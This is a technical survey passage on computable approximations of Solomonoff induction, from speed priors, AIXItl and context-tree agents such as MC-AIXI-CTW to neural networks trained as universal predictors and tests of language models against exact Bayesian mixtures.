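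Leike and Hutter describe a program for a limit-computable quantity as an anytime algorithm, which the user can stop at any moment to take a preliminary answer. That answer will be close to the truth if the program has run long enough, but the user doesn't know how long is enough. A robot that has to predict its next camera image within a sixtieth of a second must stop the program and use the current estimate without knowing whether it is close.

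Solomonoff illustrates the difficulty with a small loop. It starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and stops at 4 or below. When he wrote, people had tried every starting number up to 60 million and the loop had always stopped, but nobody had proved that it always would. Many programs in the mixture contain loops like this. Some have not finished after ten seconds, and nothing distinguishes those that need another second from those that will run forever.

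Sterkenburg points out that a cleverer stopping rule cannot restore what the ideal predictor had. Such a rule might wait until the estimate has been stable for an hour, or allow more time for each successive digit. The robot can only follow a rule that a program can follow, and the search combined with that rule is just another computable predictor, with its own diagonal sequence.

Leike and Hutter still think limit-computability matters. They require it of any theoretical ideal because an ordinary computer could not approach anything less computable, even with unlimited time. The post *A Decision Theory Can Be Rational or Computable, but Not Both* describes the same problem for decisions. A perfectly rational agent, paid for each correct answer about whether a program halts, would always answer correctly, which no computable agent can do. In the discussion below the post, its author agrees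 that it makes sense to look for ideals that can at least be approximated. This is a sensible minimum requirement, but an estimate that eventually converges may still be too inaccurate to use when a decision is due.

### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff induction say that enough data will remove the effect of the choice of reference machine, and that computable approximations can stand in for the uncomputable ideal. Neth argues that they cannot rely on both replies.

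Convergence requires each predictor to give nonzero probability to any event that the other does. Ideal predictors meet this condition because each one dominates all the others, but computable predictors may not. For example, the counting rule and the mixture that repaired it are both computable, but on the sequence 0101… the counting rule's probabilities settle at 50% while the mixture's approach certainty, so more data will never make them agree. If two approximations differ in this way because their designers chose different reference machines, the choice of machine may continue to affect predictions however much data arrives.

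If defenders accepted only approximations that agree on which sequences are possible, the whole group would rule out some computable patterns before seeing any data, because every computable predictor gives some computable sequences a probability of zero. The universal prior was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary. Defenders could also say that an AI's real beliefs are the ideal probabilities and that the approximation is only a tool for calculating them, but it is hard to see what would make this true of a physical machine, since everything it does follows from the computable program it runs.

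The dilemma seems sound, and it refutes the claim that a working approximation has a prior on which everyone must eventually agree. It matters less in practice, because Sterkenburg gives the general theorem that a Bayesian mixture almost surely converges to the true source if that source is among its hypotheses. Two approximations that both include the source of their data will therefore eventually make the same predictions. How often approximations agree in this way depends on which hypotheses their designers include.

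### When every method counts as an approximation

Sterkenburg's more basic objection to the advice to approximate Solomonoff induction is that any computable predictor counts as an approximation, given a suitable choice of reference machine and resource limit. For example, a machine could use the single digit 0 as the code for the counting rule and require every other program to start with a 1 and a million digits of padding. This machine would still be universal, but an approximation that considers only programs shorter than a million bits would contain only the counting rule.

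So calling a system an approximation of Solomonoff induction does not by itself tell us anything about how it predicts. With another choice of universal machine, a different history of machine learning would look just as much like steady progress towards the ideal. Sterkenburg thinks the practical advice comes down to including as many hypotheses as possible, and questions whether all the mathematics was needed to reach it.

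This objection relies on choosing the machine to suit the method. If the designers have to fix a machine beforehand, say an ordinary programming language with no padding, then the counting rule is one short program among many and a poor substitute for the whole mixture. But they then need a reason to choose that language, and the theory does not provide one. Sterkenburg thinks, as he does about Occam's razor, that designers would do better to examine their assumptions about the data directly.

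### The ideal as a gold standard

Solomonoff described his theory as a gold standard, which suggests that it can still serve as a standard even though no machine can reach it. Sterkenburg compares this idea to ideal epistemology, the branch of philosophy that looks for standards of rationality that no limited reasoner can fully meet. For example, nobody has perfectly consistent beliefs, but consistency still seems worth aiming for.

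For a fixed reference machine, a larger computing budget brings an approximation closer to the ideal. Suppose designers build a mixture of all programs up to some length that print each digit within a set number of steps. The proof of the regret bound also applies to this smaller mixture, so it never falls more than n bits behind any n-bit program it includes. Raising either limit extends the guarantee to new programs without weakening it for the old ones, and the diagonal argument does not rule this out.

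A larger budget never worsens the estimate of M(x), but it can make the next prediction worse for a long time. In the example of the slow programs, finding the alternator moved the prediction from 100% to 0.1%, much further from the ideal value of 89%.

We also learn little about any single approximation from knowing that the sequence it belongs to converges. The series 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …) converges to π, but its first ten terms give only 3.04. John Machin's formula of 1706 reaches 3.1416 with four terms. Both converge to the same number, so the difference in quality comes entirely from the method. Likewise, designers with limited computing power cannot learn from Solomonoff's theory whether to use it on longer programs, on slower ones or on a small set of carefully chosen models. The gold-standard reply therefore justifies studying the ideal, but it gives little help with design.

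Solomonoff considered the theory's uncomputability benign and even desirable. He argued that any complete method must be uncomputable, and that only approximations to such a method guarantee that enough searching will eventually reduce the error as far as possible. That guarantee holds for a search that can go on forever, but not for a machine that has to answer by a deadline, because such a machine is a single computable predictor.

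### Showing that the errors are small

Critical rationalists, who follow the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that knowledge grows through guesses and criticism, raise a more practical challenge. Making the ideal predictor computable requires changing it, and the resulting errors would be small or huge depending on the change. They argue that designers should therefore have to show that their changes cause only small errors.

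No general proof of this is possible, as Solomonoff acknowledged. Some critics compare the ideal to the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time that any program of a given size can run before it halts. A computer can approach this number from below by running all the programs of that size and recording the longest time any has taken to halt so far, but every computable estimate of the function eventually falls far short. The comparison is partly right. On a predictor's diagonal sequence, its total log loss exceeds the ideal predictor's by an amount that grows without limit. But a single probability can't be wrong by more than 1, so no individual prediction can be as far off as an estimate of the busy beaver function.

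Solomonoff answered that, in practice, designers need to estimate a predictor's future errors and rarely need to know its distance from the ideal. They can make this estimate by cross-validation, which means fitting the predictor to part of the data and measuring its loss on the rest. This is a good answer for an engineer, and most of machine learning relies on some version of it, but it works only if future data resemble the data in hand. If the designers hold back the last three digits of 0101010101, the alternator and its 22-bit rival both predict them perfectly, so the test cannot show which will be right about the eleventh digit. Cross-validation also works equally well for predictors unrelated to Solomonoff induction, so a good result is evidence for the particular predictor and not for the ideal behind it.

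Solomonoff induction has its own test, which scores a model by adding the length of its program to its log loss on the data. Lower scores are better. On the ten digits, the alternator scores 12, its rival scores 22, and a coin-flipper with a 5-bit program scores 15. The test separates the alternator from its rival, which cross-validation could not do, but only because the alternator's program is shorter on the reference machine.

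## Approximations that limit the programs or the hypotheses

Limiting program length and running time makes the mixture computable, but it still takes a great deal of computation because each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs to run. Some researchers have kept general programs and looked for the best way to divide computing time among them. Others have averaged over a narrower class of hypotheses, chosen so that a computer can calculate the sum exactly and quickly. Most of the agents that people have built and tested use this second approach.

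### Sharing time among programs

Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of up to i bits and gives a program of n bits 2^(i − n) steps. Each new phase doubles the number of steps a program gets, and within a phase, a program gets twice as many steps as a program one bit longer.

Suppose the 12-bit alternator needs 64 steps to print 0101010101. It finishes in phase 18, and by the end of that phase the search has used about 9 million steps. An equally fast 22-bit program finishes in phase 28, which brings the total to over 14 billion. In general, finding an n-bit program that needs t steps takes roughly 2^n × t steps, so doubling the running time lengthens the search as much as adding one bit to the program.

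Trying programs in a cleverer order is unlikely to avoid exponential growth in the work of searching. *The program is still there* (2026) considers searches that learn only how well each candidate reproduces the data, and proves that, under stated conditions, the work they must do in the worst case grows exponentially with the length of the shortest program that works. This result covers evolutionary methods as well as Levin search. To do better, a search needs other information about where the program might be. Methods like the one in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) use a policy, often learned from earlier problems, to decide which actions to try first. But these methods plan sequences of actions to solve a problem, and don't predict arbitrary data.

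### Charging programs for their running time

Levin search returns one program, while a Bayesian predictor needs an average over many. In 2002 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior, which gives slow programs less weight. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved the first general bounds on how well such priors predict and how long they take to compute. Their own version divides each program's usual weight by its running time:

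S(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) / time(p, x) over all programs p whose output begins with x

A program that takes 1,000 times as long as another loses about as much weight as if it were ten bits longer.

The regret bound still holds, with an added term for running time. If a program of n bits prints the data in t steps, the predictor's total log loss is at most n + log₂ t bits. For a 1,000-bit program that needs d² steps to print d digits, the running time adds only 40 bits to the bound over a million digits. But if a program's running time doubles with every digit, the bound rises by one bit per digit, which is no better than the loss from fifty-fifty guessing.

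Filan and his co-authors therefore state their guarantees for sources that are quick to compute. If a program can print a sequence in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of digits), the number of wrong guesses the predictor makes grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. For a random source whose probabilities are similarly quick to calculate, the expected number of extra errors over d digits is at most on the order of √(d log d).

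The penalty for slowness can reverse a prediction. In the earlier example of slow programs, the alternator took an hour to print the ten digits, and a 9-bit program that prints a 1 next took a month. If we leave out the fast 22-bit program, the universal prior gives the 9-bit program 8 times the weight of the alternator, so the probability of a 1 is 89%. A month is 720 times as long as an hour, so the speed prior gives the alternator 90 times the weight of the 9-bit program, and the probability of a 1 falls to about 1%. If the 9-bit program is the true source, the speed prior's predictor loses about 6.5 bits on the next digit before it recovers.

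A prior that penalizes running time is a smaller drawback for a machine with a deadline, which could not have waited a month for a program to finish anyway, than for someone who wants a true description of the world. When a fast rule of thumb and a slow, true law both fit the data, the prior shifts weight towards the rule of thumb.

Even with this penalty, the predictions take far too long to compute. The algorithm in the proof runs Levin's phases until the programs it has not yet counted can make little difference. For a ten-digit string of average probability and a permitted error of 10%, that takes more than 20,000 phases, the last of which alone has over 2^20,000 steps. Schmidhuber's version is exponentially faster, and takes only polynomial time on sequences that a fast program can print. But it penalizes each bit of program length twice, and a program that imitates a coin-flipper uses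 a new bit for every digit. This makes the bound useless for random sources, and Filan and colleagues left open whether this prior can learn them.

By a version of Putnam's argument, neither prior can run in polynomial time on every sequence. If one did, it would be guaranteed to learn its own diagonal sequence, which is constructed to make its predictions fail. Vladimir Vovk showed in 1989 that designers can get a fast predictor by fixing limits on time and complexity in advance. However, they lose the guarantee for every source that exceeds those limits.

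### AIXItl

In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter reported that time-limited versions of the universal prior are suitable for predicting sequences but fail when they replace the full prior in AIXI, an agent that chooses actions. He therefore designed AIXItl, a time-limited agent that searches through programs that choose actions instead of programs that predict.

Before each action, AIXItl runs every program of up to l bits for up to t steps. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will lead to. Since a program could output an enormous estimate for any action, AIXItl accepts only programs with a formal proof that they never overestimate, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter claims that AIXItl is effectively more intelligent than any other agent within the same limits of time and length. That comparison depends on what AIXItl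 can prove, so it excludes programs that perform well for reasons the proof system can't establish.

The computing time per action is of the order of t × 2^l, where l is the maximum program length in bits and t is the number of steps each program can run. For l = 100, 2^l is about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that does a billion billion steps a second would take 40,000 years to choose one action if each program ran for a single step, and 40 billion years if each ran for a million. Yet 100 bits is only about twelve characters of text, less than half the length of Legg's C program for printing 1s forever. With a million steps per program, the same computer could choose about one action a second if it considered only programs of up to 40 bits, or five characters. Hutter wrote that the computing time was still not practical.

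### Context tree weighting

A prediction suffix tree predicts the next digit from the last few. One tree might use only the last digit, while another might also use the digit before it, but only when the last digit was a 0. Each situation that a tree distinguishes is called a context and has its own estimate of the chance that the next digit is a 1. Context tree weighting (CTW), which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, is an exact Bayesian mixture of all such trees up to a chosen depth.

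The estimate in each context resembles Laplace's rule, but adds a half where Laplace adds 1:

P(next digit is 1) = (number of 1s so far + 1/2) / (number of digits so far + 1)

With a maximum depth of one, there are only two trees, one that predicts each digit without using earlier digits and one that uses the previous digit. Suppose the data are 0101010101. The first digit serves only as context for the second, which leaves nine digits to predict, 101010101.

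- The tree that ignores the past has a single estimate for all nine digits. Multiplying its successive probabilities gives the string a probability of about 0.00053.
- The tree that looks at the last digit has two estimates. Every digit that follows a 0 is a 1, and the probabilities for these five digits are 1/2, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 9/10, with a product of about 0.246. The four digits that follow a 1 are all 0s, with a product of about 0.273. Together they give the string a probability of about 0.067.

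The two trees start with equal weights, and after the data the second has 126 times the weight of the first. After the final 1, the second tree gives a probability of 0.9 that the next digit is 0, and the first gives 0.45. The mixture gives about 0.896. Its total log loss over the nine digits is 4.9 bits, compared with 9 for fifty-fifty guessing.

For deeper trees, the algorithm repeats this averaging at every branching point. Let E be the probability that a single estimate gives to all the digits seen in some context. Let W₀ and W₁ be the weighted probabilities for the two longer contexts that come from looking one digit further back. Then

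W = ½ E + ½ W₀ × W₁

The first term covers trees that stop at this context, and the second covers trees that split it. These halvings give each tree a prior of 2^(−c), where c is the length of a simple code for its shape. Larger trees therefore generally get less weight, as longer programs do under the universal prior.

The sum takes little computation for the same reason that (a + b)(c + d) takes less work than adding up ac, ad, bc and bd. At depth two, each side of the first split can stop or split again, and one multiplication covers all four combinations. The tree that never splits brings the total to five. There are 26 trees at depth three, 677 at depth four and 458,330 at depth five, and at depth ten the number of trees has 182 digits. But each new digit of data belongs to only one context at each level, so the computer has to update just eleven contexts to get the exact average over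 all those trees.

However, every hypothesis in the mixture predicts only from a short stretch of the recent past. A short program can print the binary digits of π, but no tree of practical depth is known to predict them better than a coin toss. Even patterns that a tree can represent may take a long time to learn. A tree that distinguishes every combination of the last 20 digits has about a million contexts, and its first prediction in each is fifty-fifty.

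### MC-AIXI-CTW

In *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues used context trees to build an agent called MC-AIXI-CTW. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) is a shorter account of the work and presents it as the first demonstration that Hutter's theory can lead to a practical agent.

The agent encodes its actions, observations and rewards as bits. It keeps one context tree for each bit of the next observation and reward. It uses the bits of past actions as context but doesn't predict them. A mixture of trees replaces AIXI's mixture of all computable environments.

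AIXI would compare every possible future up to its planning horizon, which is far too many even for small tasks. MC-AIXI-CTW instead samples futures using Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates an action, draws an observation and reward at random using the context trees' probabilities, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. It then uses the total reward to update the average for the first action. Later simulations focus on the actions with the best averages but also include some that have rarely been tried. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the best average.

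The researchers tested the agent on eight small tasks for which good strategies were known, and on a version of Pac-Man. For the eight small tasks, the table shows the resources the agent needed for optimal or nearly optimal play, and its average reward per step. Rewards are not comparable between tasks. The last column gives the reward when a simpler planner, which searches only over the first action and then plays randomly, replaced the tree search.

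| Task | Steps of experience | Search time per action | Average reward | With simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger behind a door | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
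| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays at random, except that after winning with rock it always plays rock again. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then play paper. The agent scored this strategy's average of 0.25 points per round. To find the strategy, it had to risk losing a round to win the next. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the best possible average against a perfect first player is 1/18, or about 0.056. The agent reached that average too, but only after five million steps, probably because such a small advantage is hard to detect among random wins and losses.

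The simpler planner did almost as well on most of the tasks, which suggests that the tasks tested the learned model more than the planning. The clearest exception was the extended tiger task, where the simpler planner lost points on average. In that task, the agent has to listen for a tiger while sitting down, then stand up before it can open a door.

MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat two earlier methods for learning from raw experience, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on all eight tasks. Active-LZ learned much more slowly, and could not run on tic-tac-toe in reasonable time because it has to list every possible observation at each step. U-Tree did well on most tasks but became too slow for long runs. The researchers wrote their own version of U-Tree, since no public one existed, and tuned it for each task. MC-AIXI-CTW was therefore competitive with similar methods of its time, on problems small enough for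 all of them.

Pac-Man was a much harder test. The game had about 10^60 possible states, and the agent could detect only nearby walls, food it could smell or see, and ghosts in its line of sight. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, and it kept improving with more experience and more search. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors. Nobody knows the best possible score, so we can't tell how close the agent came to it.

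The agent's settings help explain its limits. Each step of Pac-Man took 26 bits to record, and the context trees used only the previous 96 bits, so the agent predicted from fewer than four past steps. It also planned only four steps ahead. A model like this can learn that a visible ghost is dangerous, but it cannot build a map of the maze.

Veness and colleagues acknowledged that it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. They also had to make it explore by taking random actions, very often at first and less often later. In theory, a Bayesian agent explores whenever the information is worth more than the reward it gives up to get it, but calculating the value of information over a long future would have taken too much computation.

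### Direct descendants

Later researchers have mostly tried to widen the class of hypotheses while keeping the sum over them easy to compute. In *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022) replaced the most recent bits with yes-or-no questions about the whole history, such as whether the infection rate has risen since yesterday. The same algorithm works because a tree can branch on an answer just as it does on a bit. The agent can then use an event from long ago if one of its questions is about that event.

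In *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023) let a human expert supply new questions while the agent was running. Their agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, keeps several context-tree mixtures and weights them by how well they have predicted rewards. When a new mixture arrives, it replaces the one with the lowest weight. The researchers called it the richest direct approximation of AIXI to date.

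The agent's hardest test was an epidemic on a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 contacts between them. At each step the agent saw incomplete test results and could do nothing, vaccinate some people or quarantine the best-connected ones. It did far better than two decision-tree methods on this test and on a task in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. The taxi task used a 2 × 5 grid with the inner walls removed, instead of the usual 5 × 5 grid.

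Much of the agent's success came from the questions it was given. The experimenters simulated the expert with a program that delivered a new mixture every 4,000 steps, each with a larger share of useful questions than the last. On the epidemic and taxi tasks, the agent made little progress until useful questions arrived. Yang-Zhao and colleagues say their approach moves a huge burden of learning to the human expert. The experiments therefore show that the agent can quickly recognise a good hypothesis when someone supplies it, but not that it can find one on its own.

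In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) introduced the most recent descendant, AIQI, which does not model the environment. It uses a Bayesian mixture to predict only the total reward that will follow each possible action, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. They proved that AIQI can come as close as its designers like to the best possible behaviour in the long run if the mixture includes the true pattern of the agent's own future rewards.

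Kim and Lee's practical version of AIQI uses context trees and doesn't simulate futures, so it chooses actions much faster than MC-AIXI-CTW. With limited computing time, it did better on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, though MC-AIXI-CTW can still play optimally on these tasks with orders of magnitude more computing. Kim and Lee tested their version only on these three small tasks from the original MC-AIXI-CTW experiments. AIQI also gives little reason to expect an accurate model of reality, because it can learn which actions bring reward without predicting what it will see.

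Designers can widen a narrow class by combining mixtures. Veness and his co-authors point out that a weighted average of two mixtures is itself a mixture over both classes, and that with equal weights it never falls more than one bit behind either. But each added class needs its own efficient way of calculating the sum. Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens described three larger classes of trees in 1996, for which the computation needed for each prediction grows exponentially with depth. Context trees avoid this growth because the calculations for separate branches can be multiplied together, but programs in general have no such structure.

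## Neural networks trained as universal predictors

Context trees make a Bayesian mixture computable by restricting the hypotheses so that the sum over them is easy to calculate. A neural network can approximate a mixture's predictions without calculating that sum. The network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them a little at a time to reduce the loss on example data. If the examples come from many sources and the loss is log loss, training moves the network's predictions towards those of a Bayesian mixture over those sources. Large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots and AI agents, are first trained to predict text in this way, so some researchers regard them as rough approximations of Solomonoff induction.

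### Bayesian averaging learned from examples

Suppose a network trains on sequences from 3,200 sealed boxes, of which 2,400 hold coin-flippers and 800 hold alternators. Nobody tells the network which device produced a sequence, or even that there are two kinds. About 600 of the coin-flippers print 01 first, as do all 800 alternators. Of these roughly 1,400 sequences, about 1,100 continue with a 0, because all the alternators and half of these coin-flippers print 0 next.

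The 1,400 sequences look the same after two digits, so the network has to give all of them the same probability p of a 0. Its total log loss on the third digit is

1,100 × (−log₂ p) + 300 × (−log₂(1 − p))

The average loss is smallest, at 0.75 bits, when p is 1,100/1,400, or about 0.786. It is 1 bit for a network that predicts 50% and 0.98 bits for one that predicts 95%.

Bayes' rule gives the same number. The alternator's prior probability is 1/4, and after 01 it rises to 800/1,400, or 4/7. The mixture's forecast is then 4/7 × 1 + 3/7 × 1/2, or 0.786. After 0101, only 150 coin-flippers still match, and the best forecast rises to 875/950, or 0.92. After 00, no alternators match, and the best forecast is 0.5. A network with the lowest possible loss therefore behaves as if it were updating its beliefs about the two devices, even though its parameters stay fixed after training. It adapts through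 the calculation it performs on its context, which is the digits so far.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* gives the general result. If each training sequence comes from a source picked at random with fixed probabilities, the predictor with the lowest expected log loss is the Bayesian mixture that uses those probabilities as its prior:

P(next digit | context) = the sum over sources of P(source | context) × P(next digit | source, context)

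So the make-up of the training data acts as the prior. The result assumes that the network is large enough to represent the mixture and that training finds the best parameters. It also does little to constrain the network's predictions in contexts that the training data lacked. There are over a trillion strings of 40 binary digits, so a billion training sequences would leave nearly all of them unseen. Predictions for unseen strings depend on the network's architecture and the details of the training method.

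### Training on random programs

Designers can therefore choose a prior by choosing the data. Grau-Moya, Genewein, Hutter and colleagues did this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They ran random programs on a universal machine, with limits on length and running time, and trained neural networks to predict the programs' output.

The 12-bit alternator would then supply 1,024 training sequences for each one from its 22-bit rival. A network with the lowest possible loss on such data would make the same predictions as a universal mixture restricted to programs within the limits. Looser limits, more data and larger networks should bring it closer to the ideal predictor, as long as training still finds good parameters. The search over programs takes a lot of computation, but it happens during training, and each later prediction takes comparatively little.

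It is hard to tell how close such a network has come to the exact mixture, because sampling programs does not reveal that mixture (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026, *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*). Grau-Moya and colleagues could compare their networks only with a loose upper bound on the mixture's log loss. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* adds that the networks predicted well on inputs outside their training data, which the synthetic data alone cannot explain. A network can fit every training sequence and still make any prediction on other inputs, so these networks must have had a helpful bias before training.

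Two more experiments from 2026 extend the method. Cowsik and colleagues let the generator of random programs evolve along with the network. Shaw and colleagues trained a network to approximate the minimum description length principle, which scores hypotheses by program length plus log loss.

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language models. The researchers argue that predicting the next piece of text across huge and varied datasets amounts to compressing the data and performing Bayesian inference, with most of the computation done in advance, during training. One open problem they list is what happens to the theory when training is imperfect.

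There is no particular reason to expect a mixture over the training sources to predict other sources well. *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reports results that fit this. It tested small versions of the transformer, the type of network that most language models use. Even at this size, they predicted several types of data well after training on them, but they generally transferred poorly to types they had not been trained on. Large models transfer much better, and the averaging argument alone does not explain why.

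### The dispute over language models

One argument that language models approximate Solomonoff induction starts from how well they handle new problems. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* uses a small example to show why this needs explaining. An unknown rule maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, and it is known to map 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. Of the 19^16 rules that fit these facts, exactly one nineteenth map 0 to any given number, so a learner that treated all of them as equally likely would have learned nothing about 0.

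Experience with earlier problems does not help such a learner either, because guessing the next problem from previous ones is the same kind of task. Any system that generalises must therefore have started with a bias that did not come from its data. The paper argues that a bias towards short programs is the only known answer, and cites preliminary evidence that networks have something like it. Mingard and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found a bias towards simple functions. Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that a wide network with randomly chosen parameters is unusually likely to compute a function that a much narrower network could also compute. A narrow network resembles a small circuit, which is related to a short program but not the same. Nobody has shown that the bias extends to short programs in general.

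The success of language models shows that their bias suits the data people give them. It does not show that the bias halves a program's weight for each extra bit, because many other biases would favour the same patterns in text. It does support Solomonoff's view that a system can achieve a lot when judged only on how well it assigns probabilities to future events. It is much weaker evidence that his mixture is a useful guide to building such systems, because their designers did not set out to approximate it. They relied on architectures and training methods that worked in practice, and on enormous amounts of text in which people had already recorded what they knew.

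Other papers connect neural networks to Solomonoff induction more directly. Young and Witbrock (2025) model transformers as bounded approximations of it. Wan and Mei (2025) argue that reducing a language model's loss approximates the universal prior. Their argument uses arithmetic coding, a compression method that stores a text in about as many bits as a predictor's total log loss on it. The compressed text, the model and a decoder together form a program that prints the original text. Solomonoff's mixture includes programs like this and gives more weight to shorter ones. A better model makes the program shorter and so increases its weight.

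Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, accept this construction but question what follows from it. A text's universal probability includes contributions from every program that prints it, not only those built from one model. Adding weight to that model's programs raises a lower bound on the total probability but doesn't show that the bound is close to the total. A later version of Wan and Mei's argument assumes that the bound is close.

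The construction would also work with Laplace's counting rule in place of the language model, since any computable predictor can be used for arithmetic coding. Sterkenburg notes that researchers now often invoke Solomonoff induction to explain deep learning, and points out that any computable predictor can count as an approximation of it. If the counting rule counts as one, then calling language models approximations of Solomonoff induction cannot explain why they predict so much better than the rule does.

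Zenil and colleagues object mainly to the loss function. Log loss is lowest when a network reproduces the distribution of its training data, and the formula doesn't weight programs by length. If someone deletes half of the alternators from the training set of sealed boxes, the best forecast of the probability of a 0 after 01 falls from 0.786 to 0.70. The network's forecast therefore depends on how the data were selected, and more computing only brings it closer to 0.70.

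This is correct, and it is compatible with the Bayesian account, in which the prior also comes from the data. Neither side has shown mathematically what prior a large collection of human text amounts to. Zenil and colleagues also accept that a trained network could have learned a procedure resembling a search over programs. Experiments are needed to determine whether deployed models have done so.

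### An ideal model of training

Solomonoff's theory has no obvious counterpart to training. Its ideal predictor continues a single sequence, while a language model learns from a collection of documents and then predicts new ones. Joining the documents into one long sequence would make their order part of the evidence. If somebody had sorted them alphabetically, for example, the ideal predictor would give more weight to programs that reproduce the sorting.

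*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* avoids this with a theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1931. If the order of an endless collection carries no information, a reasoner can treat the items as independent draws from one unknown source, with a prior over what the source might be. In the hierarchical theory, the possible sources are the universal priors of all the universal machines. Training multiplies each machine's weight by the probability its prior gave to the documents:

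weight after training = weight before × P(document 1) × P(document 2) × …

Suppose two machines start with equal weight. One gives an alternating sequence a probability of 1/8, and the other gives it 1/16. After ten alternating sequences, the first machine has 1,024 times the weight of the second. Predictions for the next sequence then come almost entirely from the first machine, on which alternation has a short program. Training has changed which patterns count as simple. A language model that predicts English sentences easily after training on millions of them can naturally be described in the same way.

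The total error of the theory's predictor over a dataset can exceed the true generator's only by an amount limited by that generator's complexity, so the average excess per document shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. The predictor remains uncomputable. Its motivation also relies on an extension of de Finetti's theorem to computable sources that nobody has fully established, and on the assumption that the order of documents does not matter, which fits poorly with a collection of news articles that each refer to earlier ones.

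*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* keeps a single mixture and gives its programs access to a store of background information, which could include the training data. A pattern then counts as simple if a short program can find it using the store. For instance, the text of *Hamlet* takes few bits to specify on a machine connected to the web but many on an isolated one. The paper proves that, up to a constant, a rival predictor can beat this mixture only to the extent that the rival's code contains information about the test data that the store lacks.

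That is a better standard for a trained network than a mixture that starts from nothing. But the proof assumes unlimited computing time, so a real network with the same stored information could miss patterns that take too long to find.

### Testing deployed models

Researchers can test a model against an exact mixture of programs if the set of programs is small enough to enumerate. Zenil and colleagues used 177,591 programs that print 0s, 1s and 2s. Some repeat a single digit or a pattern of two to five digits, and others calculate each digit from the one or two before it. The researchers had 26 language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, predict sequences digit by digit.

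One test was whether the models had a fixed limit on regret, the guarantee that makes a mixture attractive. They were compared with a three-digit version of the add-a-half counting rule from context tree weighting. A mixture that gives this rule 10% of its weight never falls more than log₂(10), or 3.32 bits, behind it. After 24 digits, every model had exceeded that limit on its worst sequence. The best model was 4.5 bits behind the rule, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. For comparison, giving all three digits equal probability would result in a total loss of 38 bits.

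A gap of more than 3.32 bits is weak evidence that a model doesn't resemble Solomonoff induction, because a universal mixture might give the counting rule far less than 10% of its weight. Allowing a gap of 128 bits would be unremarkable. It matters more whether the gap stops growing. Over 256 digits, the gaps of three models settled at between 7 and 13 bits, as a mixture's gap would if it gave the rule a lower weight. The gaps of three others kept growing, though more slowly than the sequences did.

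In 80 of 91 tests, the researchers also rejected the hypothesis that a model's predictions were some weighted average of the 177,591 programs' predictions. But Solomonoff's mixture would fail this test too, because it includes other programs and so gives some probability to continuations that none of the 177,591 would print.

Zenil and colleagues' third measurement tested whether models did better on sequences with shorter programs, using a scale on which 0 matches the exact mixture and 1 matches the counting rule, which ignores program length. As model size increased, the score fell from 1.42 to 0.08 in one family, which looks like progress towards the mixture, but rose from 0.70 to 1.63 in another. Putting a space after each digit removed much of the first trend and moved one model in the second family from 2.47 to −1.74. Because the scores depend so much on spacing, they cannot show whether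 larger models are closer to Solomonoff induction.

Ozelim and Zenil, who also worked on that study, tested more capable systems with a different set of programs. They defined a machine with five instructions and enumerated all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions, which let them calculate exact Bayesian predictions. In one task, a model is given a hidden program's outputs for several inputs and has to predict the output for a new input. The exact predictor was right 98% of the time after four examples and always right after five. The models averaged 62% after eight examples, and the best reached 92%.

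A model could answer questions correctly and still give inaccurate probabilities. Ozelim and Zenil scored each model's probabilities on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the exact predictor and 0.5 is the score for typing at random. Of the 46 models whose probabilities they could read, 45 scored below 0.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, answered 86% of the questions correctly but scored 0.33.

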